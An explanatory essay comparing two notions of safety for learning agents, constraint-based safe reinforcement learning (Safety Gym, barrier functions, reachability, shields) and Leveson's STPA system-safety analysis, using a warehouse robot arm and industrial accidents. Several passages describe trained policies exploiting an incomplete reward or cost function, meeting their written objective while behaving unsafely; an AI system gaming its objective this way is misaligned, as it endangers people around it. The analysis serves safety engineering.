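# Geometric Safety Constraints and System-Level Hazard Analysis for Learning Agents

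## Two meanings of "safe" for a machine that learns

A learning agent is a machine or program that acquires its behaviour through training, whereas a conventional controller follows steps a programmer wrote. Engineers use learning agents to steer vehicles, fly drones and move robot arms, and anyone who uses one near people needs to know what would make it safe. Much of the research on learning agents defines safety as staying out of a specified set of bad states. System safety engineering instead starts from the losses people want to prevent, and examines how control over the whole system could fail to prevent them.

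A robot arm in a warehouse can show the difference between the two meanings. The arm lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. A steel fence surrounds it, with one gate for the people who collect full pallets and fix faults. A neural network trained for this job controls the arm's movements.

### How the arm learns to stack

The state of the arm and its surroundings at any moment consists of the angle and speed of each joint, the position of each box, and whether the gripper is holding anything. A state is a description within a model, so it includes only what the designers chose to record. The arm's next small movement is an action. The policy, here the neural network, is the rule that picks the action from the camera and joint-sensor readings.

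The arm learns its policy by trial and error, using a reward function that the designers write. This function is a numerical score that might add one point for each box that ends up square on the pallet and subtract five for each box dropped. Training usually starts in simulation, because a half-trained arm can break things. The policy π receives an observation o_t and outputs an action a_t, the simulator computes the next state s_{t+1} and the reward r_t, and this repeats many thousands of times. After each batch of attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, r_0 + r_1 + r_2 and so on.

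Training directly shapes only the behavior that the reward measures. If the reward gives points for boxes moved per hour and deducts none for speed near the gate, the trained policy may well swing boxes past the gate as fast as the motors allow.

### A safe arm and a safe cell

The designers can list states they want the arm to stay out of, such as the gripper being within 20 centimetres of the fence or any joint exceeding a set speed. These states make up the forbidden set, F. Under the first definition, the arm is safe during a run if it never enters F, or formally, if s_t ∉ F at every time t, where s_t is the state at time t. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for robotics, in which a robot is physically safe as long as it and its surroundings stay out of an "unsafe subset of physical states".

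Anyone with a log of the run can check whether it met this definition, and control theorists can sometimes prove beforehand that it will. Sinha and colleagues credit the formalism with decades of progress and with strong assurances on working vehicles, drones and space robots. Designers of learning agents either build the forbidden set into training as a constraint or add a safety filter after the policy to change any action that would lead into the set.

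The second definition applies "safe" to the whole cell, which includes the arm and its software, the fence and gate, the technicians, the supervisor who sets the daily target, and the managers who decide how much training the technicians get. The cell is safe if these together keep it out of conditions that can lead to a loss. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes this as treating safety as a control problem, whereas the older engineering tradition treated it as a failure problem. Controls in this sense include relief valves, maintenance procedures and government inspections. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding where control is inadequate.

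Suppose a box falls and a technician goes in through the gate to pick it up. A colleague sees that the line has stopped, shuts the gate and presses restart. The arm moves at a permitted speed, well clear of the fence, towards the pallet where the technician is kneeling. If the designers left people out of the recorded state, reasonably assuming that the fence keeps people out, the arm never enters a forbidden state, even when it hits the technician. Under the second definition, the cell was already unsafe once the technician was inside with an arm that somebody else could restart, whether or not anyone restarted it.

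The designers could make the two definitions agree about this case by lengthening their list, adding the technician's position to the state and forbidding the arm to come near it. The disagreement is therefore not over the use of distances. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe an analysis of a real aircraft-assembly cell in which one of the hazards is itself a violation of minimum separation between the robots and other objects. But this fix works only if the designers know what belongs on the list. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, work on robots that take orders through a language model. They argue that checking plans against written constraints catches what the engineer thought to check for and is "structurally blind to everything else".

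### Loss, hazard and failure

Everyday speech often blurs the differences between a loss, a hazard and a component failure. For Leveson and Thomas, a loss involves something of value to the system's stakeholders. Death and injury are losses, and so is a failed mission or a damaged reputation if the stakeholders find it unacceptable. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that, in some worst-case environment, will lead to a loss. A component failure happens when a part stops doing what its specification requires. In the warehouse, a crushed hand is a loss, a person within reach of an arm that can still move is a hazard, and a gate switch stuck in the "closed" position is a component failure.

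Hazard analysis separates hazards from losses because designers control only part of what happens. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear power plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say in where the nearest city lies. They can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. *Hazardous States and Accidents*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, expresses the relation as H ∧ E ⇔ A, meaning that an accident A occurs exactly when a hazardous state H coincides with unfavourable environmental conditions E. An airliner that lands with less than 30 minutes of fuel has been in a hazardous state, and safety boards investigate even when nobody is hurt. Similarly, if a warehouse technician picks up the fallen box and leaves unhurt only because nobody restarted the line, there was a hazardous state that an injury log would not record.

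Machinery standards use "hazard" differently from Leveson and Thomas, which causes much confusion. In ISO 12100, the standard on machine safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation is a person's exposure to it, as Obi and colleagues explain. The moving arm is therefore the hazard, and the technician's presence within reach creates the hazardous situation. Leveson and Thomas's "hazard" is closer to the hazardous situation of ISO 12100. The term "system-level hazard" refers to their meaning.

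Failures and hazards can each occur without the other. If a camera burns out and the arm halts, a part has failed but nobody is in danger. The more important case for learning agents is a system that reaches a hazardous state even though every part works as its designers intended.

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance, and the procedure was to warm it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose past its limit, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped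 the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

The protection system and the relief valves worked as their designers had intended. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots, which could be called a "failure" in a wider sense, but more reliable parts of the same design would have changed nothing. This is why distinguishing the terms is useful in practice.

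Software does not wear out. In Leveson's account, it contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. For example, when the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs, sensors on them produced a false signal, the descent software treated the signal as a landing, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas note that such false signals were normal for those legs, but the software requirements did not mention them. A trained policy has even less of a specification, because its designers supply only a reward function and perhaps a forbidden set. A policy that scores highly and stays out of the set meets that specification even if its behaviour is unsafe in other ways.

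### Robot cells, interlocks and lockout

A robot cell is an arm together with the equipment and safeguards around it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace-safety regulator's technical manual, divides the robot system into the arm, its controller, the gripper or other tool at its end, and a handheld "teach pendant" for programming. The cell also includes conveyors, worktables and other machines. Fences, light curtains or scanners mark off a safeguarded space, and in a conventional cell they keep workers away from the arm while it runs automatically.

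An interlock links a safeguard, such as a gate, to the machine. When someone opens the gate, a switch signals the controller and the arm stops. The arm still has power, so the protection depends on the control circuit keeping it still.

Lockout cuts the power itself. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a US regulation, sets out the sequence. The worker shuts the machine down, operates a device that physically blocks the energy supply, such as a disconnect switch, and locks that device. The worker then releases or restrains any stored energy, which in the warehouse could mean compressed air in a gripper line or a raised arm that might drop. Work begins only after the worker verifies that the machine is de-energized. The worker holds the key, so nobody else can restart the machine.

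Under the regulation, push buttons, selector switches and similar control-circuit devices do not count as energy-isolating devices. An exercise in OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* training material applies this rule to a robot that lubricates car parts behind a fence. The interlocked gate does not meet the requirement because opening it does not de-energise the arm.

An accident in OSHA's robot chapter shows why the distinction matters. A service worker cleaned the optical surface of a photobeam reflector while the cell was in automatic mode. Once clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker. Nothing in the account suggests that a part had broken. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout among the possible causes.

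Lockout works only if the organisation trains the technician, supplies the lock and tolerates the lost production time. A study by the United Auto Workers, an American union, attributed 83 of 414 deaths among its members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate lockout procedures, according to Leveson and Thomas. The regulation also exempts minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. So somebody at the warehouse has to decide whether picking up a fallen box qualifies. That decision greatly affects the technician's safety, but it will not appear in any state that the arm's sensors record.

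### The evidence, and how far it depends on analogy

Four kinds of evidence bear on how much the choice of definition matters. Reports of industrial robot accidents show which hazards arise in real workplaces and what people were doing at the time. Experiments with learning agents can show a trained policy satisfying a written objective or constraint while doing something its designers did not want, though simulator results do not measure how often people would be harmed. Applying STPA to a learned controller shows which scenarios the method can identify, but identifying a scenario does not by itself prevent an injury. Current robot standards and designs show which controls engineers already know how to specify and enforce.

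Of these sources, the accident reports have the most information about people but the least about learning. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, 54 of them involving stationary robots. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that 369 robot accidents injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, over 95% of them in manufacturing. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) covers deaths.

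Most of these machines were almost certainly repeating motions that a person had programmed. OSHA defines an industrial robot partly by its "variable programmed motions", and Murashov et al. observe that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. Any machines that were not just repeating programmed motions would be hard to identify. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* reports that robot injuries have no standard classification code, that injury data systems lack detail on how incidents happened, and that injuries involving newer robot technologies are poorly documented.

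These accidents therefore bear on learning agents by analogy, and the analogy is better when the danger comes from a gate, a restart button or a missing lock, because it then makes little difference what computes the arm's path. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation. People will also have to install, test and repair learned systems.

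The analogy is weaker for hazards that depend on how the arm moves. OSHA notes that a programmed robot moves predictably as long as the workpiece and environment stay the same, although rarely used parts of its program can still surprise people. A trained policy might respond to a slightly crushed box with a movement nobody on site has seen before. With cameras and suitable training, it might also avoid a person whom a programmed arm would have hit. We can't tell which effect is larger from accident counts for programmed machines.

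## Safety as staying out of a forbidden set of states

The rule s_t ∉ F does not specify how to make a trained network satisfy it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) attributes one version of the rule to Hans and colleagues, who have people label each state as safe or unsafe. Researchers have since formalized this idea in several ways. The most common only limits how much time the agent spends in F on average. Others rule out entry altogether, but they require much more knowledge of the machine and its surroundings.

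### A limit on average cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward function, and a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function c, separate from the reward, and a limit d. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for each step the agent spends in the forbidden set F and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of a run is the number of unsafe steps.

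Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of policy π over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, and let J_c(π) be its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Some versions give later steps less weight by multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γ^t for some γ just below 1. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls a limit on expected cumulative cost the most widely adopted formulation in the field.

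Training algorithms usually handle the limit by putting a price on cost. The price is a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and the algorithm works with the combined score

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The method alternates between two steps. First it adjusts the network to increase L while holding λ fixed. Then it compares the measured cost with d, and raises λ if the cost is above d or lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below d. The designer sets d and doesn't have to guess λ.

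Suppose an arm had only two policies and a cost limit of 25. The fast policy earns a reward of 30 at a cost of 60, and the slow one earns 20 at a cost of 20. With λ at zero, the fast policy scores higher, but its cost is over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.25, the slow policy scores higher. Its cost is under the limit, so λ falls, and below 0.25 the fast policy scores higher again. Real networks change more gradually, but *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes the same mechanism as one cause of the oscillation that often appears near the limit. As a remedy, its algorithm looks for a nearby action with a lower predicted cost during training and pulls the network towards it.

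Even after training stabilizes, J_c is an expectation, so the limit applies to the average over episodes and not to each episode. Suppose a trained arm is tested for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a limit of 25. In 98 episodes the arm never enters F, so the cost is 0. In the other 2 it stays in F throughout, so each has a cost of 1,000. The mean is (98 × 0 + 2 × 1,000) / 100 = 20, and the arm passes. A second arm that goes just inside F for 26 steps in every episode fails, though many people would rather work beside it than beside the first.

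The 100 episodes are also only a sample. If the true chance of a 1,000-cost episode were 3%, the expected cost would be 30 and the policy would exceed the limit, yet about 42% of such tests would include two or fewer of these episodes. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) adds a margin for sampling error to the measured cost before comparing it with the limit. For these 100 episodes, the margin is about 125 at 95% confidence, so the test would support only the claim that the expected cost is below about 145.

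Published results show a similar spread on a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues ran each method for 500 test episodes per task, again with a limit of 25. On a task in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals, a standard Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 24.4. Since costs can't be negative, at least one episode must have had a cost of about 49 or more. Their own method cut the mean to 12.6, with a standard deviation of 16.7, but by the same arithmetic at least one episode still had a cost of about 35 or more. On two of the tasks that set a speed limit for a running robot, its mean cost rounded to zero.

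A designer who cares about rare bad episodes can use a different constraint. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. Under a rule that at most 1% of episodes may cost more than 25, the arm with two disastrous episodes in 100 would fail. Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, and for this arm the worst 5% average 400. Constrained decision processes allow both of these constraints, as well as limits at each state, so the weakness in the example comes from the usual choice of constraint rather than from the framework itself.

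### Safety Gym and what it meant by "hazard"

Constrained reinforcement learning is the usual choice in good part because of a benchmark from OpenAI. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration, which means keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns by trial and error. The paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks on which researchers could compare algorithms.

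Ray and colleagues argued mainly that a designer should specify safety separately from task performance. They saw two problems with the alternative, a single reward function that includes a penalty for coming near danger. First, a designer who knows how safe the agent should be still cannot work out the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not ensure safety during training, even if the finished policy turns out well. They added that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further brings no useful gain, and that a limit d on the cost expresses this naturally.

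They also appealed to system safety engineering. They wrote that making a system safe means in practice avoiding hazards, by keeping its state and behaviour away from the circumstances that lead to harm. They cited Rausand's 2014 textbook on safety-critical systems, and named a system safety primer by Rice and NASA's general safety requirements as examples of the same perspective. The appeal is fair up to a point, since hazards in Leveson's sense are also conditions to keep a system out of. But it leaves out how to draw up the list of hazards, because a constrained learning algorithm starts work after somebody has supplied the cost function.

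Critics of constrained reinforcement learning raised a closely related objection, which Ray and colleagues addressed. Designers can get a cost function wrong just as they can get a reward function wrong, so the critics argued that constraints merely move the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its users intend) from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues replied that constraints are compatible with methods that learn objectives from human data, since those methods can learn cost functions too. They conjectured that separating "do"s from "don't"s would make safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people still applies when an agent switches from assembling widgets to assembling something else, though its old reward function may no longer be useful.

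This reply gives a reason to expect that a separate cost function will be easier to get right, but no method for checking that it is right. The experiments didn't test this conjecture either, because the benchmark provides every algorithm with a predefined cost function.

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The robot can be a small car, a four-legged walker or a simple robot that moves in a 2D plane. Each combination of robot and task has three levels. The first has no unsafe elements and the other two have increasing numbers of them, which makes 9 unconstrained environments and 18 constrained ones. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

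One kind of unsafe element in Safety Gym is called a "hazard". It is a circle on the ground that the robot can drive through, and the robot incurs a cost for each step it spends inside, although nothing in the simulation can be hurt there. The other unsafe elements are fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects that the robot must not touch. The designer decides whether contact incurs a cost, and in the first constrained level of the goal task, hitting the one vase does not. This is all reasonable in a benchmark for comparing algorithms. But avoiding every hazard shows that an agent can respond to a cost signal, not that anybody has identified the conditions that lead to harm.

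Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps and set d = 25, so a policy could spend an average of 2.5% of its steps in unsafe contact and still satisfy the constraint. They describe such thresholds as hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter chooses. They compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier method designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. The scores below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 100 and sorted by reward. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy exceeds the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

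| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 109.4 | 113.2 | 100.4 |
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24 | 2.6 | 24.5 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but also over half of the excess cost. The four-legged robot did worst. It learned to walk to its goals without constraints, but earned almost no reward with a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues ran only three random seeds per environment and warned that their hand-tuning did not show any algorithm at its best, so the table is better evidence of a trade-off between reward and cost than of how the algorithms rank.

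These results are now dated, but much of the benchmark's design is still in use. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark after the library connecting it to its physics simulator lost support in 2021. It added robots, camera-based tasks and multi-agent tasks, and kept "hazards" as areas that penalize the agent for entering. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a default limit of 25, and also tried limits of 15 and 5. The same month, Lim and Yoo published a version of the original Safety Gym tasks that runs on graphics processors.

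CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, is a faster successor with eight tasks at three levels each. They call a policy safe when its episodic cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. By that standard, PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it earned the highest reward of any safe method in only 2. P3O, a newer method, earned the highest reward of any safe method in 8 combinations but was safe in only 71%. Learning safely from camera images remains largely unsolved on this benchmark. CRAX also has a box-pushing task in which cost accrues when the robot enters a hazard but not when the box does, so here too the cost function covers only what its designers included.

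### Control barrier functions

A warehouse manager may want a stronger assurance than a low average. Control theorists can offer one if they have equations for how the machine moves. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) write these equations as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state, u is the command to the motors, f gives the change without any command, and g gives the command's effect. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in the interior of the allowed region, zero on its boundary and negative in F. The safe set is C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. Ames and colleagues define the system as safe with respect to C if C is "forward invariant", meaning that every run that starts in C stays in C.

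In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found a condition for this: wherever h = 0, h must not be decreasing. That is enough to prove invariance, but it gives a controller no guidance until the machine is already at the boundary. Forbidding h to decrease anywhere would be far too strict, because an arm could then never move closer to anything. The barrier condition lies in between:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

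The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The condition therefore allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all at the boundary. If α multiplies h by a constant k, the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt), a lower bound that approaches zero but never reaches it.

The main theorem assumes that some available command satisfies the condition at every state, and that the slope of h does not vanish on the boundary. Then any controller that always satisfies the condition, and whose commands do not change too abruptly with the state, keeps the system in C for as long as the run lasts. It does not matter how the controller was designed. A neural network can therefore propose a command u_π, and a safety filter can replace it with the closest command that passes:

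minimise ½‖u − u_π‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The filter doesn't change a proposed command that already satisfies the constraint. For equations of this form, the constraint is linear in u, so the calculation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to run inside the control loop.

Suppose a robot arm is 1.5 m from a person and must keep a stand-off distance of at least 0.5 m. Let h be the distance minus the stand-off, so h = 1.0 m, and let α multiply h by 1 per second. If the person stands still and the arm approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −1.0, so the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s. The maximum falls to 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m and to 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. An arm that always moves as fast as the filter allows approaches the stand-off distance without reaching it.

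Now the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, but the designer's equations contain no term for a moving person. The filter measures the distance correctly at every instant and still allows an approach speed equal to h. As a result, h initially falls at 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6 m/s, although the condition permits only 1.0 m/s. The true equation is dh/dt = −h − 1.6, which gives h(t) = 2.6e^(−t) − 1.6, so h reaches zero after about 0.49 seconds. By then the person has walked 0.78 m and the arm has moved 0.22 m. The filter backs the arm away once h is negative, but too slowly, and if the person keeps walking, the person and the arm meet after about 0.86 seconds.

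The arm satisfied the inequality in the filter's software at every moment. The theorem remains true, but it applies only when the person stands still.

The known fix is to let h depend on time as well as on the state. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena et al., 2026) does this for walking robots among moving obstacles by adding the rate at which h changes because the surroundings move. In the example, the condition becomes −v − 1.6 ≥ −1.0, or v ≤ −0.6. The arm must back away at at least 0.6 m/s immediately, and at close to 1.6 m/s by the time the person is near the stand-off distance. Robot standards handle the same problem by including the person's walking speed in the required separation distance.

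### Reachability analysis

The arm in that example could change its speed instantly. Real machines need time to brake, so a machine can be outside F and still have no way to avoid entering it. An arm that moves towards a person at 2 m/s and can decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m to stop. If it is 0.4 m short of the stand-off distance, it is still outside F, but no command can prevent it from entering.

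Reachability analysis finds every state from which failure is inevitable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) calls the set of these states the "backward reachable tube" and distinguishes it from the failure set, where failure has already happened. In the braking example, the tube consists of the failure set and every combination of remaining distance and speed for which the distance is less than v²/(2a).

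The full definition also allows for disturbances such as wind, slippery floors or another person's movements. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), a state belongs to the tube if, whatever the controller does, some disturbance within the assumed bounds drives the system into the failure set F within a time horizon T. The analysis treats control as a game in which the controller maximizes the distance from F and the disturbance minimizes it. The solution gives, for each starting state, the minimum distance from F that the controller can guarantee up to T. If this distance is positive, a control strategy exists that keeps the system out of F until T for every disturbance within the bounds. If a designer treated a walking person as a disturbance of up to 1.6 m/s, the analysis would cover the case in which the barrier filter failed, but it would not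 cover a person running.

Of the methods here, reachability analysis comes closest to the system-safety idea of a hazard, which also refers to a worst case. However, it considers only the disturbances the designer included in the equations.

The practical obstacle is computation, because the standard method divides the state space into a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), this limits the classical version of the method to systems with few dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, the braking example needs 10,000 points, while a six-joint arm, which has six angles and six speeds, would need 10^24.

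The tube also complicates Ray and colleagues' hope that learned constraints will transfer. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that a constraint learned from data can describe the tube rather than the failure set. The tube depends on how well the machine can brake, so a constraint learned on one arm could be too loose for a heavier arm with weaker brakes, even though the rule "do not strike a person" is the same for both.

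### Shields

A shield is a component between the policy and the machine that lets only safe actions through. Barrier filters are one way to build a shield, and using the results of a reachability analysis is another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a safe action. An action is safe in a given state if, after it is taken, some policy exists that will satisfy the constraints at every later time. If an arm speeds up until it can no longer stop, the action it took at the last moment when it could still have stopped was unsafe.

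The shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If its safe set is correct, this protects the system both during and after training. A limit on average cost cannot protect the system during training, because the agent usually has to enter F many times before it learns the cost of entry.

A shield can replace many unsafe actions with the same nearest safe action, so the agent receives the same reward for all of them and can't tell a slightly unsafe proposal from a wildly unsafe one. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They compared training in which the shield counts as part of the environment with training in which it forms the last layer of the policy, and found that aliasing was more harmful in the second arrangement. Adding a penalty for proposals far from the safe set largely closed the gap. The penalty also matters for safety because a policy that has learned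 to rely on its shield may propose dangerous actions without it.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Constrained training does not need equations of motion. Its assurance of a low average cost depends instead on whether the training algorithm reached a policy within the limit, whether the test included enough episodes, and whether those episodes resemble the place where the agent will work. Barrier functions, reachability analysis and shields offer stronger guarantees but depend on more assumptions.

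They need a correct model, or at least one whose errors stay within known bounds. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors might push a real system out of C, but note that a controller which satisfies the barrier condition will then drive it back. This is useful if a drone drifts over a boundary on a map, but little help if leaving the set means hitting someone.

The sensors must also be accurate, because the filter computes h from an estimate of the state. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) modifies barrier functions to tolerate errors in that estimate, but this still requires some idea of how large the errors can be. Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose robots map their surroundings from laser-style point measurements, say that such a robot cannot know the true safe set exactly. When they rolled a ball through a test scene, projecting the measurements onto a grid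 captured 11% of the occupied cells, a standard mapping method captured 25%, and their own method captured 98%. A filter using either of the poorer maps could have satisfied its inequality while the robot walked into the ball.

The machine also needs enough control authority, which means that its motors and brakes can carry out the filter's commands. The simple barrier filter does not limit the size of its commands. In the example with the walking person, the corrected filter commands the arm to retreat at up to 1.6 m/s, and an arm bolted to the floor soon runs out of room. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (2026) therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the specification from the smaller set in which a controller can keep the system, and counts the system as safe only if such a smaller set exists. Yamaguchi and colleagues' filter sends velocity commands to a simplified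 model of the robot, and its guarantee applies to the real robot only if the legs follow those commands accurately.

Engineers can test these three assumptions to some extent by measuring stopping distances, sensor errors and how well the machine tracks its commands. But filters have failed in tests when one of the assumptions did not hold.

The remaining assumption is that F is the right set, which cannot be checked with any of the theorems. Even if the designers of the warehouse arm had exact equations, perfect sensors and powerful brakes, and proved that its gripper never comes within 20 centimetres of the fence, the proof would not show that the technician at the pallet is safe.

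## Safety as control over the whole system

System safety engineers list the states to avoid fairly late. They first agree on the losses they want to prevent, then work out which conditions lead to those losses and who or what has to prevent each condition. Leveson (2011) set out the theory behind this order of work, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *Engineering a Safer World*. STPA is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP.

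### Accidents as inadequate control

Older accident models mostly describe a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank that lets in moisture. The tank corrodes, the metal weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. To prevent this, engineers try to break the chain, for example with stronger metal or a barrier around the tank.

This suits accidents that begin with a part wearing out. It helps less with another of their cases, in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as the test plan required. The software on the pilot's aircraft could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a better-placed live missile instead. The pilot and the software both did what they were supposed to do, and apparently nobody knew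 that the software could substitute missiles.

The basic concept in STAMP is the constraint, and an accident happens when the people and equipment responsible for a constraint do not enforce it adequately. In the Navy case, the constraint was that a test with a dummy must not release a live missile. An investigator would ask who could have enforced it, and would consider the designers of the substitution rule, the planners of the test, and whoever should have told the planners about the rule. In the tank case, the constraint was that the tank must contain its pressure, and the investigator would ask why design, inspection and maintenance did not control corrosion. STAMP therefore still includes component failures, as one form of inadequate control.

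Leveson argues that this change is necessary because safety is an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but cannot say whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it will go into. The same should hold for a trained policy. A simulator can show how often the policy drops a box, but whether the policy is safe depends on the fence, the gate and the habits of the people who use them.

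Each level of a hierarchy enforces safety constraints on the level below and needs feedback from it. Legislators constrain companies, managers constrain supervisors, and so on down to the machine. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with communication between them. An aircraft manufacturer, for instance, has to tell airlines what it assumed in its safety analysis about how they would fly the aircraft.

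### What a controller needs

Leveson takes four conditions for control from control theory. A controller must have a goal, a way of acting on the process, feedback about the state of the process, and a model of the process. A thermostat's goal is the set temperature, it acts by switching a heater, and a sensor supplies the feedback. Its model consists of the current temperature and a rule about how the heater changes it. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about safety management in nuclear power, call the same four conditions a preference function, controllability, observability and a system model.

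When the controller is a person, the process model is what that person believes about the process. Feedback keeps the model up to date. If feedback is missing, late or misleading, the controller may choose a command that suits the situation in the model but not the real one. The captain of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the mooring believing that the car-deck doors were shut. Leveson reports that in several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators relied on a valve indicator that was wired to show only that power had reached the valve, when the valve itself had not moved.

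An outdated process model can also explain the warehouse accident. Suppose the colleague looks through the fence at 10:00 and sees an empty cell, the technician goes in at 10:01, and the colleague shuts the gate and presses restart at 10:02. The colleague still believes the cell is empty because nothing has corrected that belief since 10:00, and restart would have been the right command if the cell had been empty.

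The cell controller, the computer that runs the interlock and passes commands to the arm, has a different problem. Its record that the gate is closed is accurate and current, but its process model has no variable for whether a person is inside, so more data from the gate switch would not have helped.

A trained policy also has a process model of a sort, since its network reflects how boxes, pallets and motors behaved in the simulator. The cameras and joint sensors give the policy current information about where things are, but they do not usually change what it learned about how things behave. If the warehouse switches to heavier boxes, that part of the model is out of date until somebody retrains the network, and engineers cannot simply look up the old assumption in the code. Leveson gives a similar case in which people were the source of the error. Designers of implanted pacemakers assumed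 that patients would be adults lying quietly in the doctor's office while the device was programmed. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, and the original hazard analysis no longer held.

### Losses and hazards in the cell

STPA turns the theory into four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies commands that could lead to a hazard, and then looks for reasons they might occur. Engineers can begin before they have a detailed design, when changes are cheapest.

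The losses come from the stakeholders. For the warehouse they might be:

- L-1: Someone dies or is injured.
- L-2: Boxes or equipment suffer damage.
- L-3: Deliveries leave late.

Analysts next identify the hazards, which are system states or conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson writes "will lead" where other definitions have "could lead" because almost any state could lead to an accident. An aircraft could have an accident whenever it is in the air, for example, but designers cannot prevent aircraft from flying. Leveson and Thomas turn the definition into three criteria. A hazard must be a state or condition of the system, not a fault in one component or a fact about the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be something to prevent, which excludes states the system needs to be in to do its job.

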